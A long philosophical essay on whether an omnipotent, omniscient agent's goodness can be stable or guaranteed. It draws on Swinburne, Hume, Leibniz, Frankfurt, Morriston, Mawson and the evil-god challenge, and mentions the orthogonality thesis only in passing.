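Even if there are moral truths, the agent has to act on them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his view a belief leads to action only together with a desire. The belief that the kettle has boiled will get someone out of her chair if she wants tea, but not if she doesn't. In the same way, a Humean may say, an agent could know every truth about the dam, including that it ought to save the villagers, and have no inclination to do so. (Some AI researchers hold a similar view, the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.)

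Swinburne would say that this agent does not really acknowledge a reason to save the villagers, because acknowledging a reason involves being inclined to act on it. But then it is unclear why omniscience should be enough, since an agent might know every truth and still lack the inclination. If acknowledging a reason is just knowing a truth, on the other hand, Swinburne needs some other explanation of why the agent acts.

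Martin (1985), in *The Coherence of the Hypothesis of an Omnipotent, Omniscient, Free and Perfectly Evil Being*, makes a similar objection by distinguishing two parts of having a reason. Someone who raises his hand to get a speaker's attention believes that this will get her attention, and he also intends to get it. People usually mention only one of these because the other is obvious. Martin thinks that Swinburne's argument confuses them. An agent who knows that an action is good and important has a reason in the sense of a belief, but may have no intention of acting on it. If "reason" includes the intention, the agent would act, but then knowing that the action is good and important does not guarantee that the agent has the reason.

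Martin imagines a man called Jones who kills his brother *because* it is wrong. Jones knows that he has a moral obligation not to, and he is under no duress or irrational impulse. Martin admits that in ordinary life we would look for another explanation, since people who do wrong mostly act from ignorance or impulse, and we try to think well of one another's intentions. But he sees no contradiction in the story. He concludes that there could be an omnipotent, omniscient and free being that always does what is wrong, which he calls the Absolute Evil One.

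Swinburne could ask where Jones's intention comes from. If Jones thinks the wrongness of killing is a reason to kill, he has a false belief about reasons, which an omniscient agent would not share. If he just has a taste for doing wrong, that taste is a non-rational influence, which a perfectly free agent would not have. This seems to me a strong reply to Martin's example, but it also creates a problem for Swinburne, because a taste for doing right would be a non-rational influence too. If Humeans are correct that every action needs some such desire, a perfectly free agent would have no motive to act, and would let the dam burst even though it knew why it should stop it.

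Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that reason could move an agent by itself. He described a *holy will*, which by its nature always wills what the moral law requires. People have inclinations that pull against the law, so they experience it as a command about what they ought to do. A holy will has no such inclinations. It would already will to save the villagers, so no "ought" applies to it.

William Alston worried that moral norms apply only to agents that can break them, which would cast doubt on whether such a being could be morally good. *Perfect Goodness* answers that, on Kant's view, this limit holds only for norms that take the form of commands. The moral law still applies to a holy will and explains why it acts as it does, since without the law it might act differently. A holy will is therefore a good model of an agent that stays steady because of reasons, without any pressure.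 But describing such a will does not refute Hume. If he was right, a holy will could only be one that happened to want what the law requires, and that desire would be what kept it steady.

Reasons could also fail to determine what the agent does if it had adequate reason to act against morality. Suppose that letting the dam burst would restore a rare wetland, and that this is an adequate reason to let it burst, even though morality requires saving the villagers. A perfectly rational agent could then do either. This could not happen if the morally best action were always the one that the agent has most reason to do, a view that *Perfect Goodness* discusses and notes is controversial. Swinburne makes this view true by definition. He can define it that way, but anyone who doubts that morality in the ordinary sense always outweighs everything else will then doubt that a "perfectly good" agent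 would save the village.

### Whether stability requires goodness

Suppose that Martin is right and an omnipotent agent could be thoroughly evil. Its behaviour could still be consistent. If it wanted as much suffering as possible, it might let the dam burst at once, or it might hold the dam up for twenty years first because it knew that thousands more people would move into the valley. Its aim would be as settled as a good agent's, and an observer who knew its aim and its circumstances could forecast its behaviour equally well. The villagers, who saw only that the dam held, might believe during those twenty years that the agent was good.

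Philosophers have discussed an agent like this mainly as a challenge to belief in God. Stephen Law published the evil-god challenge in 2010 and returned to it in an interview, *The Evil-god Challenge* (2024). He asks why it should be much more reasonable to believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing and good god than in an equally powerful and knowledgeable evil one. Most people reject the evil god because the world contains too much good, and Law asks why the amount of evil does not count just as heavily against a good god. Martin had already suggested that believers in an evil god could adapt the usual defences, for example by saying that the evil god gave people free will because this made the world worse overall.

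*Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) replies that the good in the world does not give us grounds for rejecting an evil god, so Law has not shown that belief in one is unreasonable. This dispute over the evidence does not affect the question of stability, because a good god and an evil god would both have a settled aim.

An objection by Edward Feser would have more effect. He argues on the website Strange Notions that classical theists do not regard good and evil as symmetrical. They hold that evil is a privation, an absence of good where there should be some, as blindness is an absence of sight. On this view, a god that lacks nothing could not be evil. Law replied that the privation view is wrong, and asked why one should not instead call good a privation of evil.

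Even if Feser is right, his argument rules out only an evil god of the classical kind. An agent that is merely omnipotent might lack many things, including kindness. Its aim need not be evil either, since an agent that cared only about preserving species could be just as stable. To be stable, an agent needs an aim that lasts, and Swinburne's argument, if it works, explains why one particular aim would last.

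Peter Forrest has replied to Law that a god with no moral character, neither kind nor cruel, would still act well. It would know what is worth doing and have the power to do it, so it would act as a good person would. An evil god would also need a disposition to act against what it knows to be worthwhile, and that disposition would require an explanation. If Forrest is right, an agent could be steady without having any character, since the villagers' lives are worth saving every night.

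Forrest's reply has the same weakness as Swinburne's argument. It assumes that knowing what is worthwhile is enough to move an agent that does not already care about anything. If Humeans are right that it isn't, a god without character would have no more motive to hold up the dam than to knock it down, and a god would be steady only if it already cared about something.

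## Acting reliably from character without being compelled

An agent that already cares about something can be very reliable. Suppose a woman is so fond of her friends that she has kept their secrets for forty years. They are sure she will keep the next one, but they do not think it logically impossible for her to tell it. Her character makes her conduct certain, even though she could have acted otherwise. If an omnipotent agent's conduct were certain in this way, others could depend on it without supposing that it had no choice.

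### Moral and metaphysical necessity

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to show that God's choices are reliable without being compelled. He debated this with Samuel Clarke in letters in 1715 and 1716. Clarke thought that God sometimes chooses for no reason beyond his own will, and that denying this would subject God to fate. Leibniz replied, in *From Leibniz's third letter to Clarke*, that there is nothing wrong with a fate that consists in choosing wisely. He objected to "a blind fatality or necessity void of all wisdom and choice".

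Leibniz called a truth metaphysically necessary if its opposite implies a contradiction. All right angles are necessarily equal in this sense, but bodies with right angles need not exist, because God could have made a different universe.

Moral necessity works through what Leibniz called final causes. Adams explains in *Moral Necessity* that an agent acts from a final cause when it does something because of the value it sees in doing it. God creates the best world because it is the best. In his fifth letter to Clarke, Leibniz wrote that moral necessity leads anyone wise to choose what is best, and leads all minds to follow whichever inclination is strongest.

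This applies to bad choices as well as good ones. Leibniz sometimes described even sins as morally necessary, though in 1711 his Jesuit friend Des Bosses got him to agree that it would be better not to.

Leibniz often said that reasons incline an agent without necessitating its choice. In a 1707 letter to Pierre Coste, he imagines deciding whether to leave. His circumstances, passions and reasons together favour one side, as weights tip a balance, and it is "certain and infallible" that he will choose that side, though choosing the other would involve no contradiction. He told Clarke that motives, unlike weights, are the mind's own dispositions and do not push it from outside, and that a mind that preferred its weaker inclination "would act against itself".

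Clarke objected that moral necessity meant only "that a good Being, continuing to be Good, cannot do Evil". That is true of anyone. A sober man cannot be drunk as long as he stays sober, but that is no reason to think he will stay sober. Adams finds the complaint plausible if "moral necessity" means obligation, as it did for lawyers at the time. But he thinks Leibniz also used the term in a stronger sense, to explain why an agent makes a choice and not merely why it ought to.

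Even in this stronger sense, moral necessity connects an agent's inclinations to its choices but does not show that those inclinations will stay the same. Leibniz's God avoids this problem by choosing only once. Leibniz told Coste that God settled the whole history of the universe in advance, since he would not regulate things "by bits and pieces". An agent that makes new decisions every day could choose differently if its inclinations changed.

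It is also hard to see in what sense Leibniz's God could have done otherwise. Adams finds two answers in Leibniz's writings. One is that a choice is contingent if the options the agent rejected are possible in themselves. The description of a world containing only a heap of sand, for example, involves no contradiction, so that world counts as possible even if a perfectly good God could never choose to make it. But this doesn't show that God could have chosen to make it.

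Leibniz's other answer depends on his theory of truth. He thought that in every true statement the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate. A finite analysis of the concepts can show this if the statement is necessary, but the analysis never ends if it is contingent. God's choice of this world is therefore contingent if no finite analysis could derive it from his reasons.

Adams uses a mathematical example to show why this may not be enough. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Suppose it is true but has no proof. Then an exception would be impossible, even though nobody could prove it. In the same way, it might be impossible for God to choose a worse world even if no finite proof would show it. Adams concludes that the idea of moral necessity is unlikely to make Leibniz much less of a determinist.

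In *Leibniz on Agential Contingency and Inclining but not Necessitating Reasons*, Garcia (2022) argues that Leibniz thought a free agent must have more than one real option, not just an alternative that involves no contradiction. Leibniz compared a person without freedom to someone in a narrow street between high walls, who can go only one way. On Garcia's reading, a judge who fines a defendant chooses freely if she was also somewhat inclined to imprison the defendant, would have done so if she had thought it best, and could have come to think it best.

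A judge could easily have reached a different conclusion, because she might have weighed the evidence differently. This is harder to imagine for an agent that knows everything. If one option is necessarily the best, and the agent could not be mistaken about this, no possible deliberation would lead it to prefer another. It might still be true that the agent would choose another option if it thought that option best, but this condition is impossible, like a triangle having four sides.

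Julia Jorati argues that Leibniz and Clarke agree almost completely about free will. Historians usually treat them as opponents, with Clarke denying and Leibniz accepting that something can determine a free choice. According to Jorati, both thought that a free action must come from the agent itself and could still be morally necessary. If she is right, Clarke could accept that God's goodness makes God's conduct certain, even though he and Leibniz disagreed about how God would choose between exactly equal options.

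### Constant, stable and essential goodness

People who say that an agent is reliably good could be making any of three claims:

- **Constant goodness:** the agent always does good in the actual world.
- **Stable goodness:** the agent always does good in the actual world, and nothing it can do would end its goodness.
- **Essential goodness:** the agent always does good in every possible world in which it exists.

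The term "stable" here comes from *God's Goodness Needs No Privilege* (Senor, 2006). A property is stable for someone if she has it at all times in the actual world and can do nothing to make herself lose it. This is stricter than requiring an agent's values to persist, since values can persist even if the agent could change them. Senor's example is Ray, who is blind and can do nothing about it, even though he has perfect sight in some possible worlds.

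Essential goodness entails stable goodness. If there is no possible world in which the agent exists without being good, it cannot do anything that would make it bad. (It might be able to destroy itself, but that would end its existence without making it bad.) Stable goodness entails constant goodness because constant goodness is part of it.

The entailments do not hold in the other direction. The woman who keeps her friends' secrets may do so all her life, although she could have started gossiping at any time. If so, her discretion is constant but not stable. An agent might also have come into existence kind by luck and be unable to stop being kind. Its kindness would be stable but not essential, like Ray's blindness.

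Senor says that a stable property is, for all practical purposes, as limiting as an essential one. This is right about the agent, which cannot do wrong in either case, but less clearly right about the people who depend on it. An essentially good agent could not lose its goodness in any way, while Senor's definition of stability excludes only the ways an agent could end its own goodness. Ray could do nothing to end his blindness, but a surgeon might have cured him in his sleep, and then it would not have lasted. Similarly, if an agent's values could change for no reason at all, its goodness is stable only if this never happens. People could therefore know that the agent was unable to corrupt itself and still not know whether its goodness would last.

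Philosophers of religion also describe God as immutable. In *The Coherence of Theism*, Swinburne distinguishes a weaker sense of the word, in which an agent cannot change its character, from a stronger sense, in which it cannot change at all. Only the weaker sense matters for stability. A merciful agent might be angry with someone on Monday and forgive him on Tuesday without any change in its character, although it would not be immutable in the stronger sense.

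Immutability concerns what an agent is like over time, whereas essential goodness concerns what it is like across possible worlds. Weak immutability does not entail goodness, because an agent might have been cruel from the beginning and unable to change. But if an agent has a good character, always acts on it and cannot change it, its goodness is stable, even if it could have had a bad character from the start. Swinburne's argument about reasons would explain why a good character lasts, provided the agent remains omniscient and perfectly free.

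### Whether complete assurance brings necessity back

Nelson Pike argued in 1969 that God is able to do wrong. He treated "God" as a title that only a perfectly good individual can hold. No one who does wrong can hold the title, but the individual who holds it may still be able to do wrong. Similarly, no bachelor is married, but a bachelor can marry and stop being one. Pike thought we can still be sure that this individual will not do wrong, because his nature is so firm and stable.

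One objection is that if God is completely certain to do right, he does right by necessity. Suppose God's nature leaves a one-in-a-million chance that he will do wrong at each opportunity. After a million independent choices, the chance that he has never done wrong is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37. After ten million it is about 0.00005. An agent that lives forever would almost certainly do wrong eventually. But if God's nature leaves no chance of his doing wrong, he does not seem able to do it.

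This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same. If good conduct strengthens a good character, the chance of doing wrong might halve with every choice. An agent that began with a one in ten chance would have a one in twenty chance at the next choice. Over an endless series of choices, the chance of even one wrong act would be at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. If the agent began at one in a billion, the total would be at most two in a billion. So an agent could have some chance of doing wrong at every choice and still be extremely likely never to do it. Leibniz thought that people can influence their own future choices in a similar way, by getting used to certain ways of thinking.

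Pike wanted more than a high probability, though, and he can reply that certainty is not the same as necessity. A man looking at his front door may be certain that it is green, although he could have painted it red. The objector may answer that the man's looking does not make the door green, whereas God's nature does produce God's actions. If that nature guarantees good actions, then a being who has it must act well. But this shows that God must act well only if God must have that nature. As long as God could have had a different nature, Pike can accept complete assurance that God will act well and still hold that God's goodness is stable but not essential.

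Pike would still have to explain what it means for a God with that nature to be *able* to do wrong. Senor imagines that he regularly lifts grey 100-pound stones but cannot touch anything hot pink because of a horrible childhood experience. He is strong enough to lift a hot-pink stone of the same weight, but he cannot lift it because he cannot bring himself to touch it. A God with a firm and stable nature might be unable to do wrong in the same sense.

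### What an agent cannot bring itself to do

An aversion to pink stones is an odd model for a good character, since the man might be glad to be rid of it. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes limits that people would not want to lose, which Frankfurt calls volitional necessities, or necessities of the will. He begins with Hume's claim that preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Frankfurt agrees that the preference involves no error of logic, but a normal person could not bring himself to act on it, even if he had the power. Someone who weighed the two options carefully and chose the scratch would still have something wrong with him, because he had thought the matter needed deciding.

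An omnipotent agent could have volitional necessities, because they do not limit its strength. It could have the power to destroy the world with a word, yet find it unthinkable to say that word.

Frankfurt traces these limits to what people care about, and especially to what they love. People who care about something want to go on wanting it. Someone who cares about her garden wants to keep wanting it to flourish, and if her interest starts to fade she will try to revive it. She would not mind losing a mere desire, such as the wish to flick a crumb off the table. Caring therefore tends to sustain itself, which is much of what an agent needs to be stable.

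This might work differently for an omnipotent agent. Frankfurt thinks that people cannot start or stop loving something merely by deciding to, but perhaps an omnipotent agent could. It would then have no volitional necessities in his strict sense, though this might make little difference to how it acts. A mother who could stop loving her baby by taking a pill would be unlikely to take it while she still loved the baby, because the baby would suffer.

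An omnipotent agent might also have nothing to love. Frankfurt holds that humans cannot help caring about staying alive and healthy, keeping in touch with other people and avoiding endless boredom. He thinks these concerns belong to human nature, and that the love of life presumably results from natural selection. An agent that did not evolve, and that nothing can injure, might have none of these concerns. Frankfurt also denies that anything is important in itself, so he cannot say, as Swinburne does, that the agent would come to care about people's lives just by knowing what they are worth.

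Volitional necessities also do not always last. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), an essay on Frankfurt's work, allows that what is necessary for a person's will now may not remain so, although escaping it would mean betraying himself. A soldier who could not have brought himself to desert at twenty may be able to at forty. Frankfurt's theory could explain why the young soldier stayed at his post, but it does not guarantee that he always will.

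Frankfurt also thinks people need some limits of this kind. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt (2009) observes that modern societies admire freedom and keep giving people more options. An omnipotent agent would have more options than anyone. But according to *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, Frankfurt argues that unless we each discover limits to what we can care about, our decisions will be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. If so, an agent that could bring itself to do anything might have no definite character.

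The essay rejects Frankfurt's argument and defends a libertarian account of how people come to care about things. Its position is somewhat plausible, because strong tendencies can make up a character just as limits can. The woman who keeps secrets is discreet even if she could bring herself to tell one. Likewise, an omnipotent agent could be definitely kind without finding every unkind act unthinkable. But it could not lack both limits and tendencies, because then nothing would distinguish its character from any other.

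Bernard Williams described a similar limit, which he called moral incapacity. Someone considering whether to inform on a colleague may conclude, "I can't." Williams thought that she could reach this conclusion by deliberating and at the same time discover something about herself. Moral incapacity differs from ordinary inability. Someone who cannot lift a car may still try and fail, but someone who is morally incapable of informing on a colleague does not try. If she tried and succeeded, she would show that she had not been incapable after all.

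A moral incapacity also applies only to what a person does knowingly. The woman might still give her colleague away by mentioning his name to a stranger who turns out to work for the police. An omniscient agent would not make this mistake, so it would not do anything it was morally incapable of doing, even by accident.

### Bonnie Chance

Wes Morriston devised a case to test whether an agent can act freely when its own nature makes its good conduct certain. Talbott (2009) quotes and replies to it in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency*. A finite person called Bonnie Chance comes into existence purely by chance, and by nature she cannot choose an option if she can see that another would be better. Nothing outside her gave her this nature, but Morriston argues that she does not do good freely, because she is "stuck" with it. In his view, her nature is responsible for her good behaviour rather than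 Bonnie herself. He thinks an essentially good God would be stuck in the same way.

Talbott asks who Bonnie is, apart from her nature. If we take away all her traits, desires and attitudes, nothing is left that could act, freely or otherwise. If she is a rational person whose judgements are sound, then those judgements explain what she does. Her later actions are not matters of chance, even though she came into existence by chance. Morriston told Talbott in correspondence that her judgements are the immediate explanation of her actions but not the ultimate one. Talbott answered that since nothing explains her existence, her actions have no deeper explanation.

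Some libertarians would say that Bonnie lacks the right kind of past. Robert Kane thinks people with free will must have been able to do otherwise in at least some of the choices that formed their characters. Bonnie made no such choices, and neither did an essentially good God. Talbott objects that people often cannot foresee how their choices will change them. Someone who works hard at being honest, for example, may end up self-righteous. Frankfurt also rejects the idea that people must have produced their own characters. He thinks a person takes responsibility for a trait by accepting it as her own, wherever it came from, and Bonnie could presumably do this.

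Talbott himself thinks that being unable to act otherwise sometimes destroys freedom and sometimes does not. An alcoholic who judges it best to refuse a drink but cannot do so is not free, whereas a mother who finds it unthinkable to abandon her baby is free, because she is unable only to act against her own judgement. Talbott adds that extra options do not always make people freer. If a young man became able to bring himself to kill his mother because of a delusion that she was an invader from space, nobody would call this a gain in freedom.

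Bonnie is free by Talbott's test, but some people with volitional necessities are not. Frankfurt allows that someone may think an action right, or even required, and still be unable to do it. A mother might decide, for example, that her baby would be better off with adoptive parents, and then find that she cannot sign the papers. She is unfree by Talbott's test, like the alcoholic, but Frankfurt could say that she has found out what she cares about most. This disagreement affects what one could expect of an omnipotent agent. If its love could overrule its judgement, an observer who knew only what was best would sometimes predict its actions wrongly.

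Bonnie's case also shows that "she could have done otherwise" has two meanings. She might have lied and stolen if she had come into existence with a different nature, but with the nature she has, she cannot choose what she sees to be worse. Her goodness is therefore not essential to her, and it is stable only if her nature lasts. Talbott is right that an uncaused beginning does not make her later choices random. However, if she could acquire her nature without a cause, it is hard to see why she could not lose it without one. A neighbour who had trusted Bonnie for thirty years would have good evidence that he could go on trusting her, but the way she came to be good would not guarantee it.

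## Whether guaranteed goodness takes away power

Bonnie Chance might have come into existence with a worse nature, and perhaps she could lose the one she has. Many theists want a better guarantee of God's goodness than that. They follow Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian who held that God is the greatest possible being, and take this to mean that God exists in every possible world and is omnipotent and perfectly good in all of them. If these Anselmians are right, God could not do wrong. Critics object that such a being would not be omnipotent, since it could not do some things that ordinary criminals do.

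### An argument that power and goodness conflict

In *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, Morriston (2001) states the objection in three premises about a state of affairs, E, that is too bad for a morally perfect being to bring about. His first example of E is the malicious torture of an innocent child.

1. If God is necessarily morally perfect, there is no possible world in which God brings about E.
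2. If God is omnipotent, God has the power to bring about E.
3. If God has the power to bring about E, there is a possible world in which God brings about E.

If God were both omnipotent and necessarily morally perfect, the first premise would imply that he brings about E in no possible world, while the second and third would together imply that he does so in some possible world. These implications contradict each other, so no one can be both omnipotent and necessarily morally perfect.

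The second premise rests on a test for maximal power. Morriston argues that a being that cannot bring about E is not omnipotent if we can conceive, without contradiction, of another being with all the same power plus the power to bring about E, because the first being's power is then not the greatest possible. The third premise comes from the libertarian idea that a free agent can either act or refrain. If there is no possible world in which a woman steals a car, it is hard to see how she could have the power to steal it.

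Flint and Freddoso answer the first premise by counting an agent as bringing something about if it knowingly puts free people in circumstances where they will do it. God might have good reason to leave people free even though some will torture, so God could bring about E indirectly. Morriston replies that someone who can get a cake only by asking a friend to bake one has less power over cakes than the friend does. He adds that E could be something worse, such as the torture of all innocent creatures forever, which no reason could justify even allowing.

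Edward Wierenga rejects the second premise, arguing that an omnipotent being need not be able to do anything that conflicts with its own essential properties. Morriston objects that we can tell McEar is not omnipotent from hearing that he can only scratch his ear, without first finding out whether this limitation is part of his essence.

### Whether an ability to do wrong is a power

Thomas Aquinas argued that to sin is to fall short of a perfect action, so the ability to sin is an ability to fall short, which an omnipotent being would not have. On this view, the ability to sin, like the ability to make spelling mistakes, is not a power.

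Morriston accepts that his argument would fail if the ability to choose wrong were only a weakness, but he thinks most modern Anselmians cannot make this reply. They explain evil by saying that God gave people a valuable freedom to choose knowingly between right and wrong, and it would be odd to value that freedom if all it added were a weakness.

Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, replies that an omnipotent being could not fail to be good. He starts from the reasons people do wrong. Aquinas recognised ignorance and weakness of will, and Mawson adds a third, which he illustrates with Mr A, who pushes his wife off their yacht so that he can live on the insurance money with another woman. Mr A knows that murder is wrong and is not overcome by passion, but he calculates that he will be happier with his wife dead and judges that his happiness outweighs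 the wrongness of killing her.

Mawson argues that none of these reasons could lead God to do wrong. An omniscient being knows what is right, and an omnipotent one has no weakness of will. Mr A kills because he sees no innocent way to get what he wants, but an omnipotent being could always get what it reasonably wanted without doing wrong. An omnipotent Mr A would not have needed the insurance money. Doing wrong would therefore always be unreasonable for God, and Mawson does not think being unable to act unreasonably is a weakness.

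*Freedom, human and divine* (Mawson, 2005) quotes Morriston's 2003 reply. Morriston was willing to grant that it is better not to be able to choose evil. It follows that the ability to choose evil is not part of the best possible combination of attributes, but it could still be a power, so perhaps the best combination does not include omnipotence. Similarly, a king who could not start a war might be a better king, but he would have less power.

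Mawson had said that the ability to do wrong is a liability for humans as well as for God, but he now thinks it is a power for humans. Suppose a friend on holiday has asked you to open her letters, and you find three job offers. You know that taking one of them would be wrong and would make her unhappy. You could hide that letter without her ever finding out, but most people feel some reason to tell her about it, which suggests that the ability to make the wrong choice is worth having. Mawson thinks it is worth having because people have limited knowledge and resources, and need to be able to do what seems most reasonable to them. God has no such limits, so the same ability would be a liability for him.

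Mawson also denies that we can tell powers from liabilities without deciding which abilities are good to have. He says that he can ruin a dinner by accident and his wife can't, but that this doesn't make him the more powerful cook. The example is less helpful for deliberate wrongdoing, because a cook who can ruin a dinner on purpose to get rid of an unwanted guest does seem to have a power that other cooks lack. Mawson would say that an omnipotent cook could get rid of the guest without spoiling the food, so it would never have a reason to use this power.

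Mawson's argument implies that omnipotence and omniscience together make an agent stable, but he has to assume that the agent wants only what is reasonable. Omnipotence only removes the need for wrongful means. An agent that enjoys watching innocent people suffer cannot get what it wants unless they suffer, however powerful it is. Mawson says that nobody can want to do wrong for its own sake, but this agent wants the suffering, not the wrongness. Only his assumption about reasonable wants excludes it, and Swinburne makes much the same assumption when he supposes that only reasons influence a perfectly free agent.

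### Whether a stronger rival is possible

Anselmians can also deny that Morriston's more powerful being is possible. If God exists in every possible world and is the most powerful being in each, no possible world contains a being with all of God's power and more.

Eric Funkhouser, whose arguments Senor sets out and criticises, thinks a being could have God's powers and also the power to stab the innocent, because we can conceive of such a being. He knows that people sometimes conceive of impossible things, but thinks there is normally an explanation. They may have described a real possibility wrongly, or they may not know enough science or mathematics, like someone who imagines that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Funkhouser says he makes neither mistake when he imagines this being.

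Senor replies that we can just as easily conceive of a being that exists necessarily, is necessarily good and is the most powerful being in every world. Conceiving of it does not seem to involve a wrong description or ignorance of mathematics either. If that being is possible, Funkhouser's rival being is not. Senor thinks Funkhouser has the weaker case, because the only evidence for the rival being is that we can conceive of it, while theists usually have other reasons for believing in God.

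This may be enough to defend belief in an Anselmian God, but it does not help someone who has met an omnipotent agent and wants to know whether to trust it. She can conceive of a necessarily good agent and of one that is able to do wrong, but being able to conceive of both does not tell her which she has met.

Morriston has a different objection to dismissing the rival as impossible. Suppose God had an essential aversion to chiliagons (thousand-sided polygons) and could not allow anyone to make one. Then no possible world would contain a chiliagon, and by the Anselmian's reasoning God's inability to make one would not count against his omnipotence. Anselmians will say God could have no such aversion. Morriston replies that we know very little about what is possible in their sense of "possible", so for all we know God's nature rules out many things we would expect an all-powerful being to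 be able to do.

Funkhouser's second argument is that even weak beings can do something God cannot, since humans can stab innocent people. This argument does not depend on a rival. Senor replies that an agent may have the power to do something but be unable to will it. For example, a man may be strong enough to lift a hot-pink stone but unable to bring himself to touch it.

Funkhouser doubts that this distinction applies to God, because the doctrine of divine simplicity says that God has no parts, and so no will separate from his capacities. Senor points out that theists could give up this doctrine. He also thinks they can keep the doctrine, because God is still strong enough for any stabbing. He could stab a body of the same size and consistency as a child's, and could destroy whole galaxies if he had a good reason.

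### Powers that an agent could never use

Senor's reply to the second argument conflicts with Morriston's third premise, because it implies that God has a power he uses in no possible world. Talbott has also defended the view that someone can have the power to do something she cannot possibly do. Aquinas suggested one way to understand this. "If a man is a donkey, he has four feet" is true, although no man could be a donkey. In the same way, it may be true that God would succeed in doing evil if he chose to, although he could not choose to.

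Morriston finds this the most attractive way out, but he rejects it too. He calls the power to succeed in what one chooses *conditional power*, and the power to make the choice *basic power*. A being with unlimited conditional power might have a mental paralysis that kept it from ever deciding anything. Such a being would not be omnipotent, so omnipotence must also require a good deal of basic power.

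Morriston then imagines a being, D, who has as much conditional power as God but can choose only what is evil or necessary for some evil. D can readily torture children, but he cannot bring himself to make a sunset unless some greater evil depends on it. Morriston thinks D is clearly not omnipotent, because D lacks control over himself. He argues that God should not count as omnipotent either, because God's goodness limits his choices just as severely.

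The comparison is fair if good and evil are simply two sets of options, but less fair if Swinburne is right that an agent always has overriding reason to do good. In that case, the only thing God could not do would be to act against reason, while D would often be unable to do what he had most reason to do.

In *Giving Up Omnipotence*, Hill notes that most philosophers think no one can have a power that is impossible to use. He considers a president who can press a button that sets off enough bombs to destroy the earth. If God exists in every possible world and would always intervene, there is no possible world in which the president succeeds. Hill thinks it is just as natural to say that the president lacks the power to destroy the earth as to say that he has the power but can never use it. Hill sees no good reason here to abandon the usual view.

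### Getting whatever one wills

Pearce and Pruss define omnipotence by the freedom of an agent's will and the agent's success in getting what it wills. A perfectly good God would never will an evil event, so his will does not fail when that event does not happen.

Hill objects that a definition of this kind can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose God were essentially unable either to move red objects directly or to will to do so. He could still get a red ball across the galaxy indirectly, by creating a wind or sending astronauts to fetch it. Hill thinks such a God would not be omnipotent, even though he would always get what he willed.

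Pearce and Pruss also have a stricter version, which requires that the agent *would* succeed even if it willed something impossible. A God who could not move red balls would fail this requirement, but Hill argues that every God would fail it. To work out what would happen if God willed every necessary truth to be false, Hill looks for the imaginary situation, among those where God wills this, that differs least from reality. A situation in which only a few necessary truths become false and God fails to get his way differs less from reality than one in which infinitely many become false and he succeeds, so God would fail.

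In *Counterpossible Dependence and the Efficacy of the Divine Will*, Pearce (2017) rejects this method. He thinks we should suppose a change in something's essence and then work out the consequences from general laws about what depends on what. For example, if his desk had artistic intentions and carved a block of marble, it would make a statue. Desks cannot have intentions, but the conclusion still follows from what it is to be a statue. Similarly, supposing that God willed every necessary truth to be false means supposing that he was irrational, but not that his will was less effective, so he would succeed.

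Pearce also explains why an omnipotent will could not fail. When a golfer tries to sink a putt, her choice causes a series of events outside her, and a gust of wind can interfere with any of them. Pearce suggests that an omnipotent being's will *grounds* its own fulfilment rather than causing it, much as clay grounds a statue. On this view, the result is nothing over and above the willing, so nothing can interfere between the two.

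Pearce accepts that if God were irrational, there might be true contradictions. He holds that God is essentially rational, so this could not happen. Logic is therefore safer than it is with Descartes's God, but only because Pearce's God is rational. An effective will does not make an agent stable, since an agent with Pearce's kind of will but no settled character would just as reliably get whatever it happened to will. Morriston's worry about basic power also remains, because it is still an open question whether a will that cannot choose evil is perfectly free.

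### Giving up essential goodness

A theist could accept Morriston's premises and give up the claim that God is good in every possible world, as Theodore Guleserian does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on divine freedom, Guleserian thinks the alternative-possibilities condition is a necessary truth. On this condition, a God who freely keeps a promise must have the power to break it. If Morriston's third premise is also true, God breaks the promise in some possible world. God may still keep every promise he actually makes, so his goodness is real, as it is on Pike's view.

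Hill objects that the reasoning this solution uses to make God's goodness contingent would make his knowledge and existence contingent too. A God who knows everything in every possible world cannot believe that two and two make five, and an essentially eternal God cannot destroy himself, yet people can believe false things and kill themselves. Hill thinks few of those willing to give up essential goodness would accept this conclusion. God would also be much harder to depend on, since a kind agent that could lose its knowledge might do terrible harm by mistake.

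Anyone who accepts Swinburne's argument could make God's goodness contingent only by making his knowledge or his freedom contingent too.

### Whether guaranteed goodness deserves praise

Guaranteed goodness might be worth less even if it takes away no power. In *On Perfect Goodness*, Keller thinks an agent who does a good action freely deserves more praise than one who does the same action of necessity. God does the best action of necessity, so for him a person who does the best action freely is morally superior to God in that action. He compares God to a rock that always does exactly what is fitting because of its nature. He concludes that perfect goodness is incoherent, because it should be unsurpassable but a free person can surpass it.

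One objection comes from Aristotle, who thought that a fully virtuous person does not need to struggle against temptation. Someone who could never be persuaded to be unfaithful seems better than someone who resists the temptation every week. Keller agrees that the first person has the better character but thinks the second deserves more praise for each act of resistance. He adds that people deserve praise for a good character only if they worked to acquire it, and God never had to. We may admire someone's natural beauty or intelligence, but he thinks we are wrong to praise her for it.

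A stronger reply is that God's goodness is unlike a rock's, because a rock does not know what is fitting. Senor says God acts as he does because he understands the reasons on both sides and sees which are stronger. When a nurse refuses to steal from a patient because she sees what it would do to him, that understanding is a large part of what we admire in her, and it is no less admirable if it leaves her unable to steal.

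Keller could still say that God deserves no *credit* for understanding so well. This may be true, but it shows that God is less good only if being good is the same as deserving credit. Keller sets aside any idea of goodness that does not involve deserving praise, so his argument does not apply to people who hold such an idea. An agent can also be stable without deserving praise. Keller himself observes that contingent goodness leaves an agent's next action in doubt, so the freedom he thinks earns praise also makes the agent less reliable.

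### What the guarantee costs

Suppose an omnipotent agent lives above a valley that it has no good reason to flood. If its goodness is only constant, it can still flood the valley tomorrow, in the ordinary sense of "can", and the people below have to rely on what they know of its character. Stable goodness seems to make the agent unable to flood the valley, which a weaker and less scrupulous agent could do with explosives.

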